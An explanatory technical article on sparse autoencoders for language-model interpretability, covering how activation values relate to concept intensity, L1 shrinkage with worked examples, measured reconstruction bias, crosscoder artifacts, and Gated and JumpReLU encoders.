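# What sparse autoencoder activation values mean and how well they track the strength of a concept

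## What an activation value is and what it could tell us

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a short list of active units, called latents, and gives each active latent a positive number, its activation value. People label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active, using labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic text". Labelling a latent this way does not show whether its activation value measures how much of the concept is present.

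An activation value is easy to read as the amount of a concept in a text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, shades its example texts by activation value, from white for none to orange for the strongest. Readers will probably conclude that a deep orange passage has more of the concept in it than a pale one. Carlson (2025) avoids that inference in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, which uses SAEs to find concepts in open-ended survey answers and records only whether a latent fired anywhere in an answer. He grants that people think of magnitude as intensity, but calls it "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property" of these methods.

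A label that covers only when a latent fires doesn't explain how strongly it fires, and the strength may carry information of its own. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a general concern that SAEs encode uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each active latent. They add that many latents make sense to people only at high values, which are the values evaluations tend to focus on.

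### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector and written x. Each entry in the list is a neuron, and most neurons do not stand for a single property of the text. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

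The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more features than its vector has dimensions and so gives each feature a direction in the space instead of its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

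An n-dimensional space has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so large spaces have room for far more features. Because these directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like several others being slightly active, which is called interference. Rare features cause less interference because they are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues said it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, although most SAE work relies on it.

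The hypothesis comes with a simple equation for the activation vector:

x = b + Σ gᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and gᵢ is the feature intensity, a non-negative number for how strongly the model represents feature i on this input. Nearly all the gᵢ are zero on any one input. The features in this equation belong to the model, while latents belong to the SAE and may or may not match features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) also makes this distinction.

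The equation combines two assumptions about how the model works, which Chris Olah calls "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Addition means that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors. Scaling means that a stronger instance of a feature is represented by a longer vector in the same direction. Reading a coefficient as the strength of a feature depends on scaling. If the vector changed direction as anger rose, instead of getting longer, no single coefficient would measure anger. Olah was not at all confident that these definitions would last.

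Even when the equation holds exactly, recovering the intensities from x is a separate problem. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation (the vector is a weighted sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a weighted sum of the vector's entries recovers each intensity to within a small error). Suppose at most k of m features are active at once. A non-linear decoder can recover all the intensities if the number of dimensions grows like k log(m/k). A linear decoder needs the number of dimensions to grow roughly with the square of k, so doubling the number of simultaneous features requires about four times as many dimensions. The paper also proves a version of the bound for features that are either on or off, which implies that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear decoder does not help much.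 An SAE's encoder is a linear decoder with these additions, so a vector may contain an intensity that the encoder cannot read accurately.

### From vector to values and back

The standard SAE has one hidden layer. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two halves as

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

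The encoder first subtracts the offset b_dec, the SAE's estimate of b, from its input. For each latent, it then multiplies the entries of the result by that latent's row of weights in W_enc, adds up the products, and adds the latent's bias from b_enc. This sum is the pre-activation. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the activation value fᵢ. The decoder multiplies each latent's column of W_dec by the latent's activation value, adds the scaled columns together, and adds b_dec back. The result is the reconstruction x̂.

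Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum of the activation values, called L1, keeps the number of active latents small, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active, which is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the encoder both detects which features are active and estimates how large they are, and that only detection needs the penalty. Later encoders separate the two tasks.

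Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one with 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Stronger mathematical methods for finding sparse decompositions exist, but Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because they can handle very large datasets, and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

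The SAE's training loss has no term for concepts or their strength, and the training data includes no ratings of, for example, how angry a text is. If activation values do follow the strength of a concept, it is because the model's own vectors vary with that strength and the SAE happened to capture the variation.

### A worked example

Take two features in two dimensions. Garg and colleagues use "cat" and "happy" to make a similar point, and the numbers below are invented. Let the cat direction be (1, 0) and the happy direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and they are well short of perpendicular. A cheerful post about a cat has a cat intensity of 2 and a happy intensity of 1. With the offset at zero, the model's vector is

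x = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Now give an SAE these two directions as its decoder columns, with encoder rows (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy, and no biases. The activation values are

cat: 1 × 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.0

happy: 0 × 2.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0

The decoder computes 2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and arrives back at (2.6, 0.8). Both values equal the true intensities, and the reconstruction error is zero. (Real training would not stop at this point, since slightly smaller values would lower the penalty by more than they raised the error.)

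The encoder rows are not the same as the feature directions. The cat row is perpendicular to the *happy* direction, so happiness adds nothing to the cat value. If the encoder had used the feature directions as its rows, it would have given 2.6 for cat and 2.2 for happy, more than double the true happy intensity. With two features in two dimensions, the encoder can avoid this. With a third feature pointing in a new direction, the cat row would have to be perpendicular to two different directions in a plane, which is only possible if the row is zero. From three features on, a purely linear reading is always contaminated to some extent, and the encoder's bias and ReLU can filter out only part of the contamination.

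### Why the decoder columns have length one

The loss as written can be reduced without making the activations sparser or the reconstruction more accurate. In the example, dividing both encoder rows by ten and multiplying both decoder columns by ten lowers the activation values to 0.2 and 0.1 and the L1 penalty from 3 to 0.3, but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Without a constraint to prevent this, training would keep shrinking the activation values, and they would have no fixed scale.

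Rajamanoharan and colleagues, following Bricken and colleagues, close the loophole by fixing the length of every decoder column at one. The activation value is then the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. In the example, the cat latent adds a vector of length 2 and the happy latent adds a vector of length 1.

Templeton and colleagues instead let the columns take any length, multiply each value by its column's length inside the penalty, and define the activation value as that product. A raw output of 0.2 on a column of length ten counts as 2.0, as before. Without that multiplication, the raw encoder outputs from this type of SAE are on an arbitrary scale. Templeton and colleagues also rescale the model's vectors before training so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. A value of 2.0 is therefore a length in rescaled units, and would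 be different in an SAE trained on the original vectors. These choices don't change the ratio between two values of the same latent in the same SAE, but a bare "2.0" is hard to interpret without knowing how the SAE's builders normalised it.

### Four claims a reader might make

A latent labelled "anger" might have a value of 0 on an email thanking a shop, 2 on one grumbling about a late parcel, and 4 on one furiously demanding a refund. One could draw any of the following conclusions from these values, each stronger than the one before.

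An activation value could tell us about *presence*, for example that there is anger in the grumble and in the demand. Most labels describe only this. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Showing that the thank-you note contains no anger takes separate evidence. Anthropic distinguishes specificity (when the latent fires, the concept is there) from sensitivity (when the concept is there, the latent fires), and has found specificity easier to evaluate.

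The activation values could put the texts in order, with the demand angrier than the grumble. The orange shading suggests this ordering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general claim that how far an activation vector lies along a feature's direction reflects how salient the feature is in the input.

*Proportion.* On this reading, the demand is twice as angry. This requires zero to mean no anger and equal steps in the value to be equal steps in anger. Values can rank texts correctly without being proportional, just as 20°C is warmer than 10°C but not twice as warm. An encoder bias can cause this. If the anger latent has a bias of −1 and otherwise matches the intensity exactly, intensities of 3 and 5 produce values of 2 and 4. The ranking is right, but a ratio of about 1.7 becomes 2.

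*Comparison across latents.* Suppose a "politeness" latent also has an activation of 2 on the grumbling email, matching the "anger" latent. Unit-length decoder columns guarantee only that the two latents add vectors of equal length to the reconstruction. To conclude that the email is as polite as it is angry, we would need a common unit for politeness and anger, and it is not obvious what that would be.

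Evidence that a latent detects whether a concept is present does not show that its activation value tracks how strong the concept is. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reduces latents to on or off, then matches them to human annotations that mark each concept as present or absent. A latent for anger could score perfectly on that test and still rank angry emails incorrectly by how angry they are.

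### Two links

We can use the activation value of 4 on the refund demand to judge how angry its writer was only if the value fᵢ tracks the model's feature intensity gᵢ, and that intensity tracks the degree of the human concept, in this case anger.

An activation value may not track a feature's intensity because of the SAE's penalty, its firing threshold, the other features in the vector, or a latent that doesn't match any single feature. Researchers can check directly how well the two match on synthetic data, where they choose the intensities, but not in a real language model, where the true intensity gᵢ is unknown.

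Even with a perfect SAE, an activation value can fail to track how intense a concept is. Garg and colleagues define a feature's value as a function of the text alone and then use that value as the feature's coefficient in the vector, so in their framework the coefficient tracks intensity by definition. But a real model is trained to predict text, and its vectors need not scale with anger the way people's judgments do. The coefficient might instead reflect the model's confidence that the text is angry, or how useful anger is for predicting the next word. A calm sentence that states "I am angry" could then score higher than a page of sarcasm that is angrier but never says so.

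Bolik and colleagues offer some evidence of such a gap. People readily agree that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers recorded which latents fired for each word, then measured how much the set for "robin" or "penguin" overlapped with the set for "bird". In most categories, this overlap had essentially no correlation with human typicality rankings. It was closer to the similarities between the model's own vectors, which earlier work had found to be largely out of line with human typicality too. At least part of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the model rather than the SAE. But the overlap measure ignores how strongly each latent fires, so the study compares latents with graded human judgements but doesn't test activation values themselves.

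It is also unclear what the degree of a concept means. Templeton and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text. They had a language model grade, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's label fitted the text that activated the latent. Anthropic later asked for relevance from 0 to 10, and told the grading model to consider both how often the text mentions the concept and how central the concept is to its meaning. These can differ. A travel guide may name the Golden Gate Bridge a dozen times in a list of bus stops, while a short poem about the bridge never names it. Neither scale measures intensity, such as how angry an email is.

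A study that compares activation values with human ratings tests both links and the rating scale at once. If the values and ratings match poorly, the comparison alone cannot show whether the problem is in the first link, the second link or the scale.

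## How the L1 penalty shrinks activation values

The L1 penalty would shrink a feature's activation values even if no other features interfered. We can calculate the amount of shrinkage for a single feature.

### One feature on its own

Suppose that one feature is active with intensity g, and that its latent's decoder column points in exactly the right direction. Wright and Sharkey (2024), whom Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit with raising awareness of shrinkage, worked through this case. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d and gives the penalty a weight of c, so a latent with the value a has a loss of

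(a − g)²/d + c·a

The slope of this expression is 2(a − g)/d + c. Setting the slope to zero gives the value with the lowest loss:

a = g − cd/2

The perfect value, a = g, therefore never gives the lowest loss. The amount subtracted, cd/2, does not depend on g. If g is smaller than cd/2, the formula gives a negative number, and the best value the latent can take is zero.

Wright and Sharkey used c = 0.002 on vectors with 512 dimensions, which makes the loss 0.512.

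| True intensity | Activation value | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.49 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

(With the loss given earlier, which doesn't divide by d, the amount subtracted is λ/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with λ = 1, where an intensity of 1 comes out as one half.)

The L1 penalty preserves the order of the intensities, apart from ties at zero. It lowers all active values by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them but not their ratios. Intensities of 5 and 1 become 4.49 and 0.49, which are still 4 apart, and their ratio rises from 5 to roughly 9. A positive value still means that the feature is present, but a value of zero could mean that the feature is absent or that its intensity is below 0.512.

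In this simple case, activation values can still be compared across latents. As long as every decoder column has length one, the L1 penalty lowers every latent's value by the same 0.512, so two features with equal intensities get equal values.

An encoder can do the subtraction with its bias, as in the invented example of the anger latent, and the L1 penalty pushes training toward such a bias.

### The statistical precedent

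Statisticians knew about this trade-off long before SAEs were applied to language models. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) proposed fitting a regression while limiting the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This limit sets some coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of useful predictors, and shrinks the remaining coefficients towards zero. "Lasso" stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator".

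*Regression Shrinkage and Selection* works out the case in which the predictors are at right angles to each other and have length one. Each coefficient is then the ordinary estimate moved towards zero by a constant amount, stopping if it reaches zero, as in the one-feature formula. Training an SAE is harder than fitting the Lasso because the SAE has to learn the directions as well as the coefficients, and one fixed encoder has to produce the coefficients for every input.

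Subtracting a constant can be the right way to estimate a value from a noisy measurement. Suppose each measurement is a true value plus random noise, and the true values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so most values are close to zero and a few are large. The most probable true value is then the measurement minus a constant, with a floor at zero. *Signal Subspaces and Sparsity* (2011), a set of university lecture notes, gives this result along with one for a bell-shaped distribution, where the best estimate is the measurement times a fixed fraction. Multiplying by a fraction preserves proportions but doesn't turn nonzero measurements into zeros, so it wouldn't produce a short list of active latents.

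This defence of shrinkage does not carry over well to SAEs. In the lecture notes, the constant depends on how noisy the measurement is. People who train SAEs instead choose λ to get the number of active latents they want, and there is no reason for the resulting subtraction to match the noise in the model's vectors.

### Two features at once

The one-feature case leaves out the overlap between directions. The derivation below starts from the loss function and extends that case to two latents. It is not a published result.

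Take the cat and happy directions from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them, r, is 0.6. Let s₁ be the amount that the cat latent loses, so that its value is g₁ − s₁, and let s₂ be the same for the happy latent. The squared reconstruction error is then

s₁² + s₂² + 2r s₁s₂

and the penalty is λ times the sum of the two values. Setting the slope to zero for each value gives two conditions:

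s₁ + r s₂ = λ/2

s₂ + r s₁ = λ/2

Their solution is the same for both latents:

s₁ = s₂ = λ / (2(1 + r))

This holds as long as both latents stay above zero. When the cosine r is 0, it reduces to the one-feature result. When r is positive, the latents shrink less, because their shortfalls point in similar directions and add up to a larger error. When r is negative, the shortfalls partly cancel, so the latents shrink more.

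To keep the numbers comparable, set λ/2 to 0.512 as before. The cat and happy latents then lose 0.512/1.6 = 0.32 each when both are active. Compare three posts:

| Post | Cat intensity | Happy intensity | Cat value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain post about a cat | 2.0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| A cheerful post about a cat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.68 |
| A plain post with slightly more cat | 2.1 | 0 | 1.59 |

The third post has a higher cat intensity than the second but a lower cat value. So even the order of two inputs on one latent can be wrong, because the amount subtracted depends on what else is active. The order can reverse only when the intensities are this close together.

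Negative cosines shrink activations more. If the happy direction had a cosine of −0.6 with the cat direction, the formula would subtract 1.28 from each latent. That is more than the happy latent's value, so it drops to zero. The best cat value is then g₁ − λ/2 + r g₂ = 2 − 0.512 − 0.6 ≈ 0.89, less than half the true intensity.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains a more extreme example. The SAE recovers two features with intensities of 1.0 and 0.8 as 0.2 and 0, while a third feature that shares no dimension with them keeps its full value. These values are consistent with the first two features being stored in opposite directions, so that their vectors cancel and leave 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The expression for the cat value gives the same result when r = −1 and the penalty is close to zero. A weaker penalty would not restore values lost this way, because the cancellation happens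 in the model's own vector.

A trained encoder cannot follow these formulas exactly. They give the best values for each input separately, but the encoder computes a latent's value from the model's vector using the same row of weights and the same bias for every input, without information on which other latents are active. It can come close by tilting the cat row slightly so that happiness adds a little to the cat value. Even then, the cat values can put two posts in the wrong order, for the same reason. How often this happens in a real SAE, with dozens or hundreds of latents active at once, depends on how much their directions overlap.

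### Measuring shrinkage in trained SAEs

Since the true intensities in a real model are unknown, researchers have measured shrinkage indirectly.

Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original vector. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

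They then tried to undo the shrinkage by removing the L1 penalty and training part of each SAE a little longer. They froze the encoder, because retraining it made far more latents active, and adjusted only the decoder and one multiplier per latent. The same latents still fired on the same tokens, but their contributions changed. The length ratios in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98, and the squared error fell by about 9% on average.

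They also tested the effect on the language model. Replacing its vectors with an SAE's reconstructions raises its perplexity, meaning that it predicts text less well. The retrained decoders removed 24% of that increase. Using the multipliers alone, without changing the decoder's directions, removed 16% of it and lowered the squared error by 6%. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also treats shrinkage as a practical problem, because values that are too low distort the reconstruction and therefore the model's later computation.

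A short reconstruction is weak evidence of shrinkage by itself. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that even an unbiased SAE produces reconstructions shorter than the originals, because whatever it fails to capture is missing from them. If an unbiased SAE misses 20% of the average squared length, its reconstructions will be about 0.89 times as long as the originals (the square root of 0.8). The penalty therefore can't fully explain ratios of 0.84 to 0.89. The retraining is better evidence, because it lengthened the reconstructions and reduced the error without changing which latents fired.

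### Relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this, the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

E stands for the average over many inputs, and x̂ · x is the dot product of the reconstruction and the original vector. The best single number to multiply all of an SAE's reconstructions by is 1/γ. If γ is 1, rescaling doesn't improve the reconstructions, even if they are poor in other ways. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too small. In the one-feature case with λ = 1, an intensity of 1 is reconstructed as 0.5, so γ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

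SAEs trained with the standard L1 loss have a γ below 1 in most settings Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested, and γ falls as the penalty grows. The trend is clearest in ten SAEs trained on the attention outputs of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Four of them are shown here. Their λ values apply to a rescaled version of the loss, so they can't be compared with the 1.024 implied by the earlier example.

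| λ | Average number of active latents | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 330 | 0.895 |
| 0.00003 | 50 | 0.841 |
| 0.00005 | 25 | 0.786 |
| 0.00009 | 11 | 0.715 |

People who want a short, readable list of latents choose a high penalty, so the SAEs that are easiest to read tend to have the most heavily shrunken values. (Gated SAEs, which keep the penalty away from the magnitudes, have a γ close to 1.)

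Some of the Gemma-7B SAEs don't fit this pattern. Their γ was above 1, in one case as high as 2.18, which would mean reconstructions that are far too large. In most of these runs, the great majority of latents never fired, so a strange γ can also be a sign that training went wrong.

γ can also be close to 1 when weak activations lose much of their value, because strong activations dominate both averages. Suppose a single latent is active with an intensity of 5 on half of its inputs and 1 on the other half, and each value shrinks by 0.512. Its γ is 0.89, close to the 90% of intensity that remains on the strong inputs, but less than half remains on the weak ones.

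### Re-optimising the values

A third method adjusts the activation values directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran the encoder as usual and recorded which latents were active. Keeping those latents and the decoder fixed, they then searched for the non-negative activation values that gave the smallest squared error. This search will raise the encoder's values if the penalty has pushed them down, and leave them unchanged if they were already the best ones for those latents.

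In SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the values rose on average. Gao and colleagues ran the same test on TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input. Those values changed less, and they rose about as much as they fell. The adjustment improved the reconstructions of both types but closed only part of the gap between them. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty therefore has values that are too low and is also worse than a TopK SAE at choosing latents or at learning their directions.

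Bal (2026), an independent researcher, repeated the test from scratch in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* and quantified the result. He used synthetic data from a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the other ten. He trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's vectors and compared two of them, each with about four active latents per input, using 5,000 vectors held out from training.

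| SAE | Reduction in squared error | Average change in active values |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

So nearly all of the L1 SAE's reconstruction error came from the values rather than the choice of latents. The 22.5% figure is specific to this toy network and penalty, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a language model. But the direction of the effect matches what Gao and colleagues found, and Bal concludes that L1 values are a biased basis for ranking features by magnitude, setting alarm thresholds or comparing strength across inputs.

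Correcting the TopK SAE's values removed almost two thirds of its error too, even though the correction didn't change their average. Some individual values were too high and others too low, so the errors cancelled out in the average. Removing the L1 penalty removes a bias, but the value on any one input can still be wrong.

### Frequent latents lose more

We can't tell from these averages whether the penalty subtracts a constant amount from each activation value or a fixed percentage. The difference matters for interpreting the values because a fixed percentage would leave their ratios intact. If every value of a latent were 20% too low, twice the value would still mean twice the intensity.

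Wright and Sharkey's retrained SAEs allow a partial test of the one-feature formula, since the retraining shows how much each latent had to be scaled up. If the formula is right, latents with weak activations should need larger multipliers, because a constant loss is a bigger share of a small value. How often a latent fires should not affect its multiplier, because the formula does not include frequency.

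They tested both predictions on layer 5 of Pythia-70m. The multiplier had a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of a latent's average strength, as predicted. Its correlation with the logarithm of firing frequency was 0.786, which contradicts the second prediction and is slightly stronger than the correlation that supports the first. Strength and frequency are related, but this doesn't account for the result, because the correlation with frequency was still 0.65 when strength was held fixed.

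The amount added to each latent followed a similar pattern to the multiplier. It was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08), as a constant subtraction would be, but it rose with frequency (0.57). With frequency held fixed, it also rose with strength (0.38), so the subtraction wasn't constant.

The penalty seems to affect latents that fire often and weakly the most, but the simple theory explains only why weak firing matters. Why frequency matters is unclear. Wright and Sharkey discuss a separate effect in which noise from other features lowers the values of rare latents, but they did not expect it to show up here because retraining the decoder can't correct it. The two-latent formula allows for some effect of frequency, since a latent that fires often shares its inputs with more of the other latents, but this could increase or decrease the loss depending on the signs of the overlaps.

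This undermines the only comparison that the one-feature case left intact, because two features with equal intensities would get different values if one were common and the other rare. The correlations compare one latent with another, so they don't measure how the shrinkage varies between inputs of the same latent. They also cover only one layer of a very small model.

### Weak features that disappear

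According to the one-feature formula, a feature below a certain intensity gets an activation value of zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found a version of this effect in a real model, where it had misled people about what the model represents (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE trained on two models at once, in this case the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each latent has one activation value but two decoder columns, one for each model. If the base model's column has shrunk to zero, it seems that the concept exists only in the chat model and that chat training created it.

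The L1 penalty in a crosscoder multiplies a latent's activation value by the combined length of its two decoder columns, one for each model. When a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push the base column to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. The penalty shrinks the column here rather than the activation value, but the size of a latent's contribution is the activation value times the column's length, and Templeton and colleagues use "activation value" to mean that product.

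To test whether the concept was really missing from the base model, the researchers looked at the part of the base model's vectors that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where a feature wrongly removed by the penalty should still be present. They scaled the latent's chat column by the activation value and measured how much of it was in the base model's reconstruction error, relative to the chat model's. The ratio should be close to zero for a concept that is truly absent from the base model, but it was around 0.5 for some latents.

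The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the checks for being specific to it. Some failed because of complete shrinkage, and others because different latents already covered the same concept in the base model. A second crosscoder, trained with a TopK-style rule and no L1 penalty, had ratios close to zero, and most of its chat-only latents passed the checks.

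Anyone who took the zeros in the L1 crosscoder at face value would have wrongly concluded that chat training created many concepts that the base model already had. The study covers the middle layers of small models, but crosscoders that other researchers trained independently had the same problem.

### Repairing the values

The simplest correction is to multiply each latent's values by a constant, as Wright and Sharkey did. This corrects the average length but doesn't restore the proportions between values. For the latent with intensities of 5 and 1, the best multiplier is 1.125, which turns 4.49 and 0.49 into 5.05 and 0.55, still a ratio of about 9 to 1. Adding 0.512 back to every active value would fix the ratio if every active value had lost that same amount. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a correction that both rescales and shifts. Neither rescaling nor shifting can recover the intensity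 of 0.5, because the latent did not fire.

Other researchers change the penalty during training. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent its own penalty weight, which is lower for latents with high average activations. The weight has a floor, for instance a tenth of the usual penalty, so the strongest latents still shrink, but only slightly. Weakly active latents get a heavier penalty because the method treats them as likely noise. By the one-feature formula, a strong latent and a weak one therefore lose different amounts, so the same value on both no longer implies the same intensity.

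Another option is p-annealing, which *Aligned Training* (2026) combines with its own training method. It replaces the sum of the activation values with the sum of their p-th powers, and lowers p towards zero during training. When p is below 1, the penalty rises more and more slowly as a value grows, so it pushes large values down less than small ones. As p approaches zero, the penalty approaches a count of the active latents, which does not fall when an active value shrinks. But the finished SAE has the same architecture as a standard ReLU SAE, so each latent's bias still both determines whether the latent fires and shifts its value when it does.

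## Gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders: separating detection from magnitude

In a standard ReLU encoder, each latent's bias both determines whether the latent fires and shifts its value, although only the first of these, detection, needs to be pushed towards sparsity. Newer encoders therefore give detection its own parameters and train the size of the value only to reduce reconstruction error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy example to illustrate the conflict between detecting a feature and estimating its magnitude. A feature is present on half of all inputs, and an encoder measures how far each vector lies along the feature's direction. When the feature is present, the measurements are around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features produces measurements around 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

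A ReLU that starts at 0 gives accurate values when the feature is present, but it fires on half of the inputs without the feature. A ReLU that starts at 1 fires on only 16% of those inputs, but it outputs the distance from 1, so a measurement of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output corrects the typical measurement of 2, but turns 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3. The solution is to use a cut-off of 1 to determine whether the latent fires, but measure its value from 0. Measurements of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 then keep their values, and 0.9 becomes 0.

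A cut-off doesn't make all the surviving values equally trustworthy. With the numbers in this example, about 40% of the values between 1 and 1.5 come from inputs without the feature, compared with 4% of the values above 2.5. (Rajamanoharan and colleagues had not tested the toy model against real SAEs, and warn that it could be "totally off".)

### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes two calculations for each latent. Let p be the dot product of the latent's row of encoder weights with x − b_dec. The gate path checks whether

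p + b_gate > 0

and outputs 1 if so and 0 if not. The magnitude path computes

ReLU(ρp + b_mag)

where ρ is a positive multiplier learned for each latent. The activation value is the product of the two outputs, so a closed gate gives zero and an open gate passes the magnitude through unchanged.

Both paths use the same direction and differ only in their biases and scale, so a Gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than a standard one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried giving each path its own direction, which made the SAE slightly worse.

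For example, let b_gate be −2, ρ be 1.5 and b_mag be 0.5. If p is 3, the gate is open and the value is 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 5. If p is 1.9, the magnitude path computes 3.35, but the gate is closed, so the value is 0.

Training a gate is awkward because its output is a step. SAEs learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. A step is flat everywhere except at the jump, so a slight change in the gate's bias almost never changes the output, and training gets no signal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this with a loss that has three terms:

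L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_frozen‖²

Here πᵢ is latent i's gate pre-activation, p + b_gate, before the step.

- The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, calculated from the final activation values. It trains the magnitude path and the decoder.
- The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate pre-activations. It pushes gates to close, and does not touch the magnitude path's scale or bias.
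- The third keeps useful gates open. It treats the positive gate pre-activations as if they were activation values, decodes them, and measures the error of the result.

The L1 penalty shrinks the substitute values in the third term. If these values could influence the decoder, it would adapt to values that are too small. The third term therefore uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so that its error signal changes the gates but not the decoder's directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder, the SAE performed worse, which is consistent with the L1 penalty harming the parameters it reaches.

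The separation is incomplete. The two paths share a direction, so the L1 penalty can still change the direction along which the magnitude path measures.

### A gate with shared weights is a threshold

A Gated SAE with shared directions is equivalent to an encoder with one path and a different activation function. The gate is open when p + b_gate > 0. Multiplying by ρ, which is positive, and adding b_mag to both sides gives

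ρp + b_mag > b_mag − ρ b_gate

The left side is z, the pre-activation of the magnitude path. The right side doesn't depend on the input, so it is a fixed threshold, θ. The latent's value is z if z exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise. This function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold.

In the example, θ is 0.5 − 1.5 × (−2) = 3.5. The gate opens when p exceeds 2, and z is 3.5 at p = 2, so the latent is always either 0 or greater than 3.5.

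### How much the gate corrects

Gated SAEs largely remove the average shrinkage. Their relative reconstruction bias, γ, is close to 1 in most runs on Gemma-7B, including those on the layer 20 attention outputs, where SAEs with an L1 penalty on their values shrank their reconstructions heavily. The table compares SAEs of the two types that have similar numbers of active latents.

| Active latents, L1 SAE | γ, L1 SAE | Active latents, Gated SAE | γ, Gated SAE |
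|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.715 | 10 | 0.997 |
| 25 | 0.786 | 23 | 1.009 |
| 50 | 0.841 | 55 | 0.994 |

One exception is a Gated SAE on layer 6 of Gemma-7B, which had a γ of 2.56. Dead latents are an unlikely explanation, because 85% of its latents were in use.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether correcting the activation values accounts for the rest of the Gated SAE's advantage. They froze SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on a single-layer language model and learned a new scale and shift for each latent, which they applied to the pre-activation only when estimating the value. The corrected SAEs had the same architecture as a Gated SAE and the same directions as the original L1 SAEs.

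This rescale-and-shift correction removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement from full Gated training. The rest must come from better encoder and decoder directions, so the L1 penalty had made those directions worse as well as lowering the values.

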